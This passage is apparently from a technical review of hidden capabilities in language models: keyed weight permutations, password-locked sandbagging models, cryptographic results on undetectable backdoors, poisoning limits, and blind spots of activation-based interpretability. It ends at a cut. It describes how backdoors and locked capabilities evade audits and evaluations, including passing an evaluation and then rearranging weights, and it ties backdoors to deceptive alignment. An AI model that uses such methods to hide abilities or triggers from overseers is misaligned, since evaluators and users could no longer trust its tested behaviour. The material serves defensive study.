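### How a Tiered Language Model is trained

In June 2026, El Feghali and colleagues adapted the method to language models for a more benign purpose. A developer who releases a model's weights gives everyone the same capabilities, including any that are dangerous in the wrong hands. With a Tiered Language Model, the developer would release one set of weights publicly and give a key only to authorized users, who could then unlock more. The existence of the second model is no secret here, only the key. (*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) pursues the same goal with separately trainable modules, while Choi, in *Secret Coordinates*, uses keyed symmetries, which preserve the function, to make unauthorized editing harder.)

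They define a configuration as a function $C$ that takes a model's weights $\theta$ and returns the same values with some of their positions swapped. The public configuration leaves every weight in place. The keyed configuration $C_K$ swaps units between layers, where a unit is either a whole attention head or a single feed-forward neuron with its incoming and outgoing weights. The weights that move, called $S$, make up about 5% of the model. One key for the smaller of the two main models swaps two pairs of heads and 878 pairs of neurons.

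Such a key would take up about 6 KB in the most compact encoding, compared with 3 MB for an adapter, a small set of extra weights that gives similar performance on the private task. According to the page for McGill-NLP's *TLM-70M*, one of the released models, applying the key a second time restores the public configuration exactly.

Training has two stages. The first uses ordinary public text and runs it through both configurations. If $\ell(\theta)$ is the prediction loss, the two groups of weights receive different gradients:

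$$g_S = \nabla_S\,\ell(C_K(\theta)), \qquad g_{\text{rest}} = \tfrac12\nabla_{\text{rest}}\,\ell(\theta) + \tfrac12\nabla_{\text{rest}}\,\ell(C_K(\theta)).$$

Training updates the movable weights using only the keyed configuration, and the remaining 95% using both. Because the movable weights are not adjusted for the public configuration, training reduces that configuration's loss by making it depend on the other weights. By the end of this stage, both configurations are competent language models, and the public one is less sensitive to later changes in $S$.

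In the second stage, El Feghali and colleagues freeze the 95% and train $S$ on private data through the keyed configuration. They minimize

$$\ell_{\text{private}}(C_K(\theta)) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_{\text{before}}\,\Vert\,p_{\text{now}}\bigr), \qquad \beta = 0.1,$$

where the second term compares the public configuration's predictions on public text before and during this stage. They also add a small penalty on the size of the weights in $S$. The KL term steers the changes toward directions that are nearly inert for the public configuration on ordinary English. The same changes have a large effect once the key has moved the weights to other layers.

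The first stage was necessary. When El Feghali and colleagues applied a key to a normally trained model and tried to repair the result by fine-tuning, its loss on public text started above 5 and never fell to that of the tiered model. The tiered model of the same size had a loss of about 3.1 after pretraining.

Running every batch through both configurations doubles the compute needed for pretraining, but running the keyed configuration only once every 20 steps adds about 5% and works nearly as well. In a separate comparison, the public configuration needed about 6% more training steps than an ordinary model to reach the same loss.

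### What the two configurations could do

El Feghali and colleagues built models with 180 million and 650 million weights, using harmless skills as stand-ins for dangerous ones. They trained the keyed configuration of the larger model on 4 billion tokens of Spanish. Its Spanish predictions improved steadily and its English stayed the same. The public configuration did not improve at Spanish or get worse at English.

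They also trained the larger model to follow instructions. A language model judge chose the keyed configuration's answers about 50% of the time at the start and more than 85% of the time after 500 steps, while the public configuration's win rate fell to about 15%. The two rates add up to about 100%, which suggests that the judge compared the configurations with each other. If so, the public configuration's win rate fell because the keyed configuration improved. The public configuration's loss on English text stayed flat, which fits that explanation.

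In the clearest test, El Feghali and colleagues trained the keyed configuration of the smaller model on biographies of 400 fictitious people, each with an age, a profession, a hobby and a salary. They gave the model three of a person's attributes and asked for the fourth. The keyed configuration recalled all 400 biographies, while the public configuration recalled none at any point during training.

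A model can also have several keys. In a version with 180 million weights, three keys moved separate groups of weights and unlocked German, then Turkish, then Spanish. Each new level kept the languages already unlocked, and the loss on public text changed by less than 0.005 throughout.

### Attacks without the key

El Feghali and colleagues also used the biographies to test whether an attacker could extract the private knowledge. In the first attack, they fine-tuned the public configuration on half of the biographies and tested it on the other half. The model learned the first half within a few passes but recalled none of the second, even after 100 passes. A model that had never contained the biographies gave the same result.

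This is good evidence that ordinary fine-tuning does not switch on the keyed memory, but it is weaker evidence about skills. A model cannot infer one invented salary from another, but it can learn a skill such as Spanish from examples, and no key can stop someone from training the public weights on Spanish text. For skills of that kind, a key can at most force the attacker to do that training.

In the second attack, part of the key had leaked. When the attacker applied a random subset of the correct exchanges, recall stayed near zero until the subset included more than 90% of them, then rose steeply.

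The difficulty of recovering the rearrangement depends on whether the attacker can check guesses one pair at a time. An attacker who knew which 1,756 neurons move, but not how they pair up, would face more than $2^{8000}$ possible pairings. But there are only about 1.5 million possible pairs, and it would be feasible to test each one separately. Recall was a poor guide for such a search because it stayed near zero, but the loss might fall slightly with each correct exchange. The attacker might be able to measure that loss without the private text, because the keyed configuration also learned ordinary English. El Feghali and colleagues did not try such a search and list it among the untested attacks.

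The third attack looked for the movable weights themselves. In the fine-tuned models, neurons that the key moves tended to have smaller weights than others in the same layer. An attacker who picked the units with the smallest weights identified the moved units with an F1 score of 54.2% in the model trained on biographies and 52.0% in one trained on Spanish. El Feghali and colleagues told the attacker how many units to select, so each F1 score equals both the share of selected units that were correct and the share of moved units that were found. Random guesses would score about 5%.

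The penalty on the size of the movable weights may partly explain this trace. El Feghali and colleagues fine-tuned the model with three keys without that penalty, and its trace was weaker, with an F1 of 33.3% for the same attack. That model also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not show whether the penalty caused the difference.

Finding the moved units does not reveal how they pair up, so this attack did not unlock anything. But it could shrink the search for the key, and it might help detect whether a model has a hidden configuration. The experiment did not test the second use, because it only located moved units in models known to have a key. Ordinary models also have neurons with small weights, which could be mistaken for moved units.

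El Feghali and colleagues acknowledge these limits. Their models are tiny by current standards, and larger ones might leak in new ways. They tried only three attacks, did not examine activations, and offer no proof of security. McGill-NLP has published models of several sizes together with their keys, so researchers can test new attacks against a known answer.

### Why passwords in the prompt are weaker

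An older way to lock a capability is to put a secret in the input. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. One coding model with 7 billion weights learned to write code as badly as a model with 1 billion weights when the password was missing. This kind of lock is a backdoor triggered by the password.

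On tasks with long answers, such as coding and mathematics, fine-tuning on a single correct solution often recovered most of the hidden ability without the password. Fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples. Training on one subject also unlocked the hidden ability in others, even when each subject had its own password.

Rewarding correct answers, without demonstrations, also often unlocked the capability, but only if the locked model sometimes got an answer right. In mathematics, the locked model imitated a model so weak that there were few correct answers to reward. Demonstrations still unlocked small models that had been locked from the beginning of training, but it took two to four times as many as for models locked afterward.

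A password-locked model can produce both its locked and unlocked behavior with the same arrangement of weights, and the password determines which one appears. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) describes one model whose activations had a value of about −28 along a certain direction when locked and +68 when unlocked. Setting that value by hand had little effect up to a threshold, and then the hidden ability appeared. In eleven models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, edits of this kind at a few layers recovered 94% to 101% of the gap between locked and unlocked performance.

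That method needs recordings of the model in its unlocked state. In a Tiered Language Model, no prompt puts the public configuration into that state, so an attacker would need the key to make the recordings.

El Feghali and colleagues contrast the result of their first attack with how easily password locks fail, but the two experiments hid different things. Greenblatt and colleagues mostly locked skills, which carry over from one problem to the next, while the biographies are unrelated facts. Locking the same biographies behind a password and repeating the attack would be a fairer comparison. Password locks may also improve, since *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes newer versions designed to withstand prompting and further training.

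### What behavioral tests can say

Even password locks can defeat tests based only on behavior. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, two of which hid abilities behind a password, and a second team had to identify which ones did. Using transcripts, prompts and measurements of activations, the second team classified one of the five models correctly. When the researchers later allowed training, a single correct demonstration restored the hidden abilities of both locked models. But training sometimes improved the honest models too, and the second team still classified only two of the five correctly.

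Behavioral tests are even weaker evidence about a keyed configuration. Prompts cannot rearrange the weights, so every test of the released model measures the public configuration. That configuration scored zero on the biographies, both before and after fine-tuning, although the same weights in another order held all 400. Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026) likewise argue in *Capability-Gated Language Models* that accuracy at chance shows how any model behaves, but not which capabilities someone could still access. Their system restricts each user by switching off parts of the weight matrices, and they claim protection only against users who cannot change the weights.

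Testing can still estimate what people without the key can do with a given amount of prompting and fine-tuning. Another reason to include fine-tuning in these tests is that some planted behaviors appear only after a user fine-tunes the model, as *Watch your steps* shows.

An evaluation's results carry over to deployment only if the operator runs the weights in the order the evaluator tested. El Feghali and colleagues could apply a key to models with up to a billion weights in less than 4 milliseconds, so an operator with a key could pass an evaluation in the public configuration and rearrange the weights immediately afterward.

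## Whether a backdoor can be found by reading the weights

Unlike a keyed configuration, which does nothing until someone rearranges the weights, a backdoor is already part of the function the network computes. Anyone who knows the trigger can activate it by sending an input that contains the trigger. An inspector with white-box access therefore has access to the whole mechanism, but whether they can recognize it depends on how the attacker inserted it and on what the weights would have looked like without it.

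### Room for a second behavior

The edit with $t=5$ could plant a backdoor in the toy network because the usual data do not constrain the output at (1, 0). In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) apply the same idea to data poisoning, in which an attacker adds mislabeled examples to the training set. They define memorization capacity as, roughly, the number of separate regions outside the clean data that a model could label either way without changing how it classifies the clean data. They prove that a poisoning attack can succeed if and only if this capacity is above zero on inputs that carry the trigger. Large networks probably have plenty of this capacity, since they have so many flat directions.

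Unlike a payload, a backdoor cannot hide in an exact symmetry, because it has to change the output on at least one input. The clean and backdoored networks therefore compute different functions, but an inspector usually has only one of the two networks and does not know which inputs to try.

### Detection as a statistical test

Honest training involves random choices, such as the starting weights, so it produces a distribution of possible networks. An attacker's method produces another distribution. An inspector who receives a single set of weights $\theta$ has to decide which of the two it came from. If a test $A$ returns 1 when it flags a model, its advantage is

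$$\bigl|\Pr[A(\theta)=1 \mid \text{clean}] - \Pr[A(\theta)=1 \mid \text{backdoored}]\bigr|.$$

A test that flags 5% of clean models and 65% of backdoored ones has an advantage of 0.6. If half of all models contain backdoors, it classifies 80% of them correctly. With unlimited computing time, the best possible advantage equals the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

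In the toy network, plain gradient descent leaves $t$ at its random starting value. Suppose those values follow a standard normal distribution. An edit to $t=5$ would stand out, since honest training would give a value that far from zero only about once in 1.7 million runs. But an attacker who only wants to keep the output on (1, 0) from falling below its original value of 2 can simply flip the sign of every negative $t$. The best test then flags every positive $t$, which catches all the backdoored models but also flags half of the clean ones, for an advantage of 0.5.

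To do even this well, the inspector must know which combination of weights to check. In a layer with thousands of inputs, the attacker can keep that combination secret.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) bases its definition on such a test. In its example, a bank pays an outside service to train a classifier for loan applications. The service returns the classifier but keeps a secret key, which lets it alter an application slightly so that the classifier reverses its decision. The backdoor is undetectable, relative to a particular honest training algorithm, if every polynomial-time test has a negligible advantage. A negligible advantage shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in a security parameter $n$ as $n$ grows.

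A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one by sending inputs and observing outputs, and white-box undetectable if no efficient test can do so even when it can read every weight.

### The black-box theorem

The black-box result uses digital signatures. The holder of a private key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot forge one. Goldwasser and colleagues add a signature checker that runs alongside the original classifier. If part of an input is a valid signature of the rest, the checker sets the output. Otherwise, the original classifier does.

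A simple version of the backdoor activates when the input satisfies a checksum. If the attacker picks an $n$-bit checksum at random, any fixed input satisfies it with probability $2^{-n}$. With 40 bits, a tester who tries a million inputs has about a one-in-a-million chance of activating the backdoor. But anyone who reads the checksum in the weights can construct a trigger. Digital signatures remove this weakness because the weights contain only the public key.

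The theorem holds for every training procedure, provided that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and most of modern cryptography depends on them. Without the private key, no efficient method can find an input on which the altered network differs from the original, even with full access to the weights. Seeing existing triggered inputs does not help anyone without the key make new ones.

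Goldwasser and colleagues do not disguise the signature checker, so someone who reads the weights might notice a component that honest training would not produce. They could then reject the model without learning a trigger. Scrambling the circuit might hide the checker, but Goldwasser and colleagues note that the standard guarantee for scrambling methods is too weak to make the backdoor white-box undetectable.

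### The white-box theorems

For their white-box results, Goldwasser and colleagues use networks whose first layer is random and stays that way. The random Fourier features algorithm produces a classifier of the form

$$h(x)=\operatorname{sgn}\Bigl(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\cos\bigl(2\pi(g_i\cdot x+b_i)\bigr)\Bigr).$$

The algorithm draws each row $g_i$ from a Gaussian distribution and each phase $b_i$ uniformly between 0 and 1. Training sets only the output weights $w_i$. The attacker runs this algorithm on the client's data and tampers only with the random numbers.

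In a network without the backdoor, the phases are independent of the rows, but in a backdoored network each phase is close to a value that depends on the row's component along a secret direction. An inspector who knew the direction would see the pattern immediately. Finding the pattern without knowing the direction is a problem called continuous learning with errors. Solving it would also give an efficient quantum algorithm for finding approximately shortest vectors in arbitrary lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). If no such algorithm exists, the backdoor is white-box undetectable.

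The guarantee holds for any method of training the output weights, including methods designed to resist small malicious changes to the input. An inspector therefore cannot efficiently distinguish a robust classifier from one in which the key holder can flip the answer on every input.

The other white-box result concerns a network that averages the outputs of one hidden layer of random ReLU neurons and compares the average with a threshold. Here the inspector's problem is sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA).

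### Finding one sparse spike

Principal component analysis looks for directions in which data vary most. Here the data are the $m$ rows of the first layer, each with $d$ weights. The inspector has to decide between

$$g_i\sim\mathcal N(0,\,I_d)\qquad\text{and}\qquad g_i\sim\mathcal N(0,\,I_d+\theta\,\nu\nu^{\mathsf T}).$$

In the clean case, the covariance is the identity matrix, so the weights have variance 1 in every direction. In the backdoored case, the variance is $1+\theta$ along one hidden unit vector $\nu$, which has only $k$ nonzero entries. (In this test, $\theta$ is the strength of the spike, not the network's weights.)

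For example, a layer might have 10,000 inputs, 10,000 neurons, and a spike of strength 0.5 along a direction $\nu$ that is spread evenly over 100 inputs. Someone who knows $\nu$ can project every row of the weights onto it and measure the variance. The expected variance is 1.5, compared with 1 without the spike. The standard error is about 0.014, so the difference is about 35 standard errors.

Without $\nu$, the obvious tests fail. The weights on each of the 100 affected inputs have variance 1.005, only a third of a standard error above the usual 1. Ordinary principal component analysis also fails because, with as many rows as columns, chance alone produces directions with a measured variance of about 4, which hide a spike of 1.5. Given enough rows, checking every possible set of 100 inputs could reveal a much fainter spike than these tests can, but there are more than $10^{241}$ such sets.

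A better test could exist even if a few tests fail, so the evidence for hardness comes from a reduction, a way of turning one problem into another. *Computational Lower Bounds for Sparse PCA* (Berthet and Rigollet, 2013) showed that an efficient test for sufficiently faint sparse spikes would also solve cases of the planted clique problem that researchers believe to be hard.

In the planted clique problem, someone draws a random graph on $n$ nodes, joining each pair with probability ½. They may then pick $k$ nodes and join all of them to one another, forming a clique. The task is to tell whether they did. In a random graph with a million nodes, the largest clique that arises by chance has fewer than 40 nodes, so a planted clique of 100 is a clear anomaly. But each of its members gains only about 50 extra connections, while the number of connections per node has a standard deviation of 500.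 A clique of 1,000 adds about 500 connections per member, and efficient methods can find cliques of roughly that size.

No polynomial-time algorithm is known for cliques much smaller than $\sqrt n$, according to *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted $\Theta(\sqrt{n})$-cliques* (2026). Researchers have proved that several broad families of algorithms fail on cliques this small, including those that rely on statistical averages or on low-degree polynomials. *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (2026) builds public-key encryption on the conjecture and a second assumption. That paper's version of the conjecture allows a test an advantage of up to ⅓, so it would not by itself guarantee the negligible advantage that Goldwasser and colleagues require.

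Sparse PCA might stay hard even if someone found a better clique algorithm. *Optimal Average-Case Reductions to Sparse PCA* (Brennan and Bresler, 2019) gave the first reduction that matches the best known algorithms at every sparsity for Gaussian data of the kind in this test. For very sparse spikes, hardness requires only a weaker conjecture about cliques much smaller than $\sqrt n$.

### A gap in the ReLU example

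Goldwasser and colleagues state the hardness of sparse PCA too broadly. They allow any spike strength $\theta$ that stays bounded as the network grows, and any $k$ up to $\sqrt d$. With a million inputs, a million neurons and a spike of strength 1 spread over 32 inputs, the weights on those 32 inputs have variance 1.03 instead of 1. The standard error is 0.0014, so an inspector who measures the variance of each column finds these inputs at 22 standard errors. To escape this test, the spike's strength has to be roughly $k/\sqrt m$ or less, which is 0.03 here. The paper's proof requires a trigger longer than $1/\theta$, so the trigger would then be more than 30 times as long as a normal input.

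The network in this example also has an obvious weakness without any backdoor. With random Gaussian rows, the average of the ReLU outputs is close to $\lVert x\rVert/\sqrt{2\pi}$, so it depends almost entirely on the length of the input. For an input of length 1, the average is about 0.40. Adding any vector of length 3 at right angles to the input raises it to 1.26 in a clean network. In a backdoored network with $\theta=0.5$, adding a vector of the same length along the hidden direction raises it to 1.52. Both values exceed the threshold, which Goldwasser and colleagues assume is at most 1.

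The example therefore supports the claim that a faint sparse direction can escape an efficient inspector, but not that this backdoor would be much use to an attacker. The Fourier features result does not have this problem, because its trigger works by flipping the sign of the cosines.

### What "undetectable" leaves open

Every such theorem compares the backdoored weights with a specific honest distribution. Goldwasser and colleagues can write theirs down exactly, because the first layer is pure Gaussian noise. Ordinary training changes all the layers, and nobody has a formula for the resulting distribution of weights. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) names this as the likely obstacle to a full proof for modern networks, and supports its own claim of undetectability with experiments and an idealized model. Work from May 2026 extends a Goldwasser-style guarantee to pretrained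 image classifiers. For any such guarantee, the inspector should check whether an honest developer would have produced the reference distribution. If not, the inspector might reject both the reference and the backdoored model.

The guarantees also depend on unproven assumptions, some of which recent work has tested. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, describes a new quantum algorithm for attacking certain lattices with extra algebraic structure. As these lattices grow, the algorithm becomes far faster than earlier methods. The Fourier features theorem relies on lattices without that structure, and Anthropic found no improved attack on those. Its other results strengthen the case that these unstructured lattices are secure.

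In October 2026, OpenAI's model refuted a different assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns how fast any algorithm can solve large logic puzzles. The backdoor theorems do not depend on it. But Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm is no better than exhaustive search on any input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. A result about growth can therefore be irrelevant to inputs of practical size. Likewise, a problem that becomes infeasible as $d$ grows may still be solvable for a layer with 4,096 inputs.

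*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proves that, for a large class of deep networks, the distributions of backdoored and honestly trained weights are close in total variation distance. Some backdoors can therefore be hidden without any computational hardness assumption.

An undetectable backdoor can still be exposed, prevented or neutralized. In each white-box example, the trigger is a fixed vector that can be added to any input. Anyone who obtains one triggered input and its original can subtract one from the other to get the key, then check the weights along that direction. A client can also prevent the attack by supplying the random numbers and requiring proof that the service used them. Goldwasser and colleagues show that averaging a model's outputs over noisy copies of an input can neutralize backdoors with small triggers, even if no one has detected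 them.

### Why poisoned labels cannot carry a cryptographic secret

Many attackers control only some of the training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that such an attacker cannot install a trigger rule that is too hard for a defender to learn, because the attacker relies on training to learn the rule.

Let $V(x)$ be 1 if $x$ is a trigger and 0 otherwise. The attacker labels a sample $S$ of inputs according to $V$, pairing triggers with a malicious response and other inputs with normal ones. The rule must reach the model only through these labels, and the inputs must come from the same distribution on which the attacker wants the backdoor to work. Training on $S$ gives a model $M$. Let $B(M,x)$ be 1 if $M$ gives the malicious response to $x$. Then

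$$h_S(x)=B(\mathrm{Train}(S),\,x)$$

predicts whether $x$ is a trigger. If the backdoor misses a fraction $\varepsilon_1$ of triggers and fires on a fraction $\varepsilon_0$ of other inputs, the error of this prediction is at most

$$\varepsilon_1\Pr[V(x)=1]+\varepsilon_0\Pr[V(x)=0].$$

A defender with an equally large labeled sample can run the same training procedure and get an equally good copy of the rule. If no efficient algorithm can learn $V$, training cannot install it. Hiding a secret key inside the rule does not help the attacker, because the key affects the weights only through the labels.

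Kaneko tested this on four instruction-tuned language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 integers between 0 and 1,023, and the rule had the form

$$V_w(x)=1\quad\text{if}\quad (w\cdot x \bmod 1024)\ \ge\ 512.$$

In the easy version, the secret $w$ picks out one of the 16 positions, so the rule only checks whether the number there is at least 512. In the hard version, $w$ consists of 16 random integers, which gives $2^{160}$ possibilities. The attacker trained each model on 10,000 triggers, along with other examples. The defender trained a fresh copy of the same base model to answer yes or no, using an equally large labeled sample. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy.

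| Model | Easy rule: attacker | Easy rule: defender | Hard rule: attacker | Hard rule: defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91% | 91% | 51% | 48% |
| Llama-3-8B | 89% | 86% | 50% | 51% |
| Mistral-7B | 86% | 85% | 50% | 51% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94% | 93% | 51% | 50% |

*Accuracy on new inputs, averaged over three runs.*

On the hard rule, the attackers' models still classified 82% to 87% of their training examples correctly. They had memorized many of the examples without learning a rule that worked on new ones. The hard rule is difficult for the attackers' gradient-based training to learn, but with only 16 numbers it is not cryptographically secure, and a specialized algorithm might recover $w$.

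The match between attacker and defender also held for more familiar backdoors. Kaneko trained models to respond when an input contained all of $k$ chosen strings, for $k$ from 1 to 10, and recorded how many examples each side needed to reach 5% error. The sample sizes rose in steps of about three, and the two sides never differed by more than one step. For three published attacks, which use sentence structure, writing style or word statistics as triggers, attackers averaged 86%, 79% and 90% accuracy, and defenders averaged 84%, 80% and 88%.

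All this assumes that the defender already has many correctly labeled triggers. Everyday traffic may contain none, and a defender who has thousands of them already knows that the model has a backdoor. Kaneko acknowledges that the theorem concerns reconstructing the rule, not detecting or removing a backdoor. The defender in the proof also learns nothing from reading the suspect weights, since rerunning the training requires only the labeled sample and the public training procedure.

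In one experiment that relaxed the assumption, Kaneko used an existing search method, PICCOLO, to propose likely triggers and labeled each one by whether the backdoored model gave the malicious response. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. With three to eight, the defender needed about one step more. With nine, some runs failed to reach the target even with 10,000 examples, and with ten, most failed. The search looked for inputs that made one particular response more likely, and the defender knew that response, which a real defender might not.

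### Judging one input at a time

A defender may not need labeled triggers if they only have to decide whether a particular input is suspicious. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study this as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function $f$ from a known class of functions that output 0 or 1. A trigger $x^*$ is then drawn at random from the distribution. The attacker replaces $f$ with another function $f^*$ from the class, which must differ from $f$ at $x^*$ but on no more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all inputs. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to tell which.

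The attacker must commit to the original function $f$ before learning the trigger $x^*$. Otherwise, they could choose an $f$ that already behaves oddly at $x^*$ and "insert the backdoor" by removing the oddity. The defender could not then tell which of the two functions the attacker had altered.

With unlimited computing time, the defender's success depends on the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. The highest probability of winning that the defender can guarantee is

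$$\max\bigl(\tfrac12,\ 1-\Theta(\mathrm{VC}\cdot\varepsilon)\bigr).$$

The defense that achieves this relearns the function. The defender labels a random sample of inputs with the suspect function, uses a learning algorithm to predict the output on the questionable input, and compares the prediction with the function's actual output. Repeating this on new samples and taking a majority vote reduces errors. For a class with VC dimension 1,000 and a backdoor that affects one input in a million, each sample would contain about 200,000 inputs. Each sample has at most a 20% chance of including an altered input, and the whole procedure fails in about 1.5% of games.

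The VC dimension of large networks grows at least roughly with the number of weights. For a model with billions of weights, the theorem therefore helps only if the backdoor affects far fewer than one input in a billion. The general procedure also takes exponential time. An efficient defense exists for any class that an efficient algorithm can learn. But Christiano and colleagues prove, under two cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defense exists for the class of all polynomial-size circuits. Their attacker uses obfuscation, which rewrites a circuit so that no efficient test can distinguish it from the rewritten form of another circuit with the same behavior. Even a defender given the complete circuit and the trigger does barely better than guessing.

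This is a stronger barrier than the one in Goldwasser's white-box examples, where a triggered input and its original together reveal the key. Neural networks can implement any such circuit, so networks in general have no efficient defense either. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their obfuscated circuit, but they find it much more plausible that a trained network could be obfuscated in a looser sense.

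Decision trees, which classify an input through a series of yes-or-no questions, show how reading the mechanism can help. A leaf that takes 20 questions to reach receives about one random input in a million. If a backdoor changes the answer on at most one input in $10^{12}$, the trigger must reach a leaf at least 20 questions deep in either the original tree or the altered one. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than 0.1% of random inputs reach a leaf that deep. The defender can therefore flag any input that reaches a very deep leaf, without running the tree on any other input.

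The same approach is harder to apply to logical formulas. A defender could look for a gate where the trigger produces a combination of inputs that is otherwise very rare, but Christiano and colleagues give an example, which Thomas Read found, of a formula with a single trigger and no such gate. On random inputs, every gate in the formula receives every possible combination at least an eighth of the time. The formula is equivalent to a simpler one in which the rare condition is easy to see, so a defender might have to rewrite a formula before inspecting it. An inspector who checks a network's neurons one at a time could face a similar problem.

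Christiano and colleagues study backdoors partly as a model of deceptive alignment, in which an AI system cooperates when it detects signs of training and behaves differently when they are absent. They point out that nothing would make the trigger random in that case, so defenses that depend on relearning might fail. But unlike the defender in the game, the developers would have the training data and a record of the training process.

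### How the backdoor got in

Kaneko's result is consistent with those of Goldwasser and of Christiano, because the attackers control different things. An attacker who can edit the weights directly does not need training to learn the trigger rule, so the rule can be as hard as cryptography allows. Kaneko cites Draguns and colleagues (2024), who build cryptographic functions into a transformer's weights so that even someone who can read the weights cannot efficiently find an input that triggers the backdoor.

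| What the attacker controls | Result | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Labels of some training examples | A defender can relearn the trigger rule (Kaneko) | The defender has as many labeled examples as the attacker used |
| Random numbers used in training | No efficient test of the weights detects the backdoor (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Random-feature networks; hardness of lattice problems or planted clique |
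| The finished network | No efficient search finds a trigger, but the added component may be visible (Goldwasser and colleagues) | One-way functions exist |
| The choice of function, with a random trigger | Efficient defense for efficiently learnable classes, none for general circuits (Christiano and colleagues) | The defender sees the suspicious input; obfuscation and one-way functions for the negative result |

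A developer who trains a model on data from strangers, but controls the code and the random numbers, mainly has to worry about the first row. Someone who downloads finished weights has to consider every row, because whoever trained the model could have used any of these methods. Verifiable training records, or a trusted earlier version of the model to compare the weights with, would narrow the possibilities.

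## Blind spots and false findings in methods that study activations

Most interpretability research studies activations instead of weights. A researcher runs the model on a set of inputs, records the activations and looks for structure in them. This can explain how the model handles those inputs, but it is less reliable for finding what else the weights contain. Content that no tested input activates does not appear in the recordings, and experiments that alter activations can produce effects that never occur in the model without intervention.

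### What the methods take as input

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of the input, such as whether a sentence is true, from the activations. A sparse autoencoder learns many directions and represents each activation vector as a combination of a few of them. In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on one input, replaces some of its activations with values recorded on another, and observes how the output changes.

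Probes, sparse autoencoders and activation patching all start from activations on chosen inputs. In the toy network, the edit with $t=5$ leaves both neurons' activations unchanged on the usual inputs. A probe or sparse autoencoder trained on those inputs would therefore be the same for the original and the backdoored network, and patching activations between any two of those inputs would have the same result in both networks. A single recording on the input (1, 0) would reveal the difference, because the first neuron's activation there is 6 instead of 1.

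More varied inputs reduce this blind spot, but only for content that some input can activate. They would not help with a payload stored in the order of the neurons, or with a keyed configuration, which no prompt can run.

Patching can go further than the other two methods by combining parts of two activation vectors into one that no input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If natural activations fill a disc of radius 1, taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. They found similar departures from natural activations in language models with three common methods, including one that replaces activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions. Some departures are harmless because later layers ignore them.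 Others activate pathways that normal inputs don't use, which a researcher can mistake for the model's usual mechanism.

### Disconnected and dormant directions

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain one way this happens, using two definitions. A subspace of a component's activations is causally disconnected if changing the activations in it never changes the output. It is dormant if swapping its values between normal inputs almost never changes the output substantially, but setting it to some other value would.

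Feed-forward layers, also called MLPs, usually have a large disconnected subspace. In GPT-2 Small, each of these layers has 3,072 neurons, and an output matrix turns their activations into 768 numbers. The null space of this matrix therefore has at least 3,072 − 768 = 2,304 dimensions, three quarters of the total. Activations can vary strongly between inputs along these directions, but the output matrix removes the variation. Dormant directions may also be common, since Llama and Qwen used few activation dimensions in the measurements described earlier.

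To patch along a single direction, a researcher takes a vector $v$ of length 1 and the activations $h_A$ and $h_B$ on two inputs, then replaces $h_B$ with

$$h_B' = h_B + (v\cdot h_A - v\cdot h_B)\,v.$$

The patch uses the vector $v$ both to measure how much the two inputs differ and to set the direction in which to add that difference. The patch can change the output only if the inputs differ along $v$ and later layers respond to $v$, but one part of $v$ can meet the first condition while a different part meets the second.

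Let $u$ be a disconnected direction along which the inputs differ and $w$ a dormant one along which they do not, both of length 1 and perpendicular to each other. If $v=(u+w)/\sqrt2$, the inputs differ along $v$ by $u\cdot(h_A-h_B)/\sqrt2$, and the patch adds

$$\tfrac12\,\bigl(u\cdot(h_A-h_B)\bigr)\,(u+w).$$

Later layers ignore the change along $u$ but respond to the change along $w$. Patching along either direction alone would not affect them, since they ignore changes along $u$ and there is no difference along $w$ to copy.

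Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that turns a number $x$ into three hidden numbers, $h=(x, 0, x)$, and outputs $2h_2+h_3$, which equals $x$. The first hidden number is disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third carries $x$ to the output. The table shows the results of running the network on $x=1$ and patching in hidden values from $x=5$.

| Patched direction | Hidden numbers | Output |
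|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First number | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second number | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Sum of the first two, $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Difference of the first two, $(1,-1,0)/\sqrt2$ | (3, −2, 1) | −3 |
| Third number | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| All three numbers | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

Patching along the sum changes the output from 1 to 5, just as patching the third number does. A researcher who looked only at the output could conclude that the first two numbers carry the signal.

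### A direction that seems to encode the order of names

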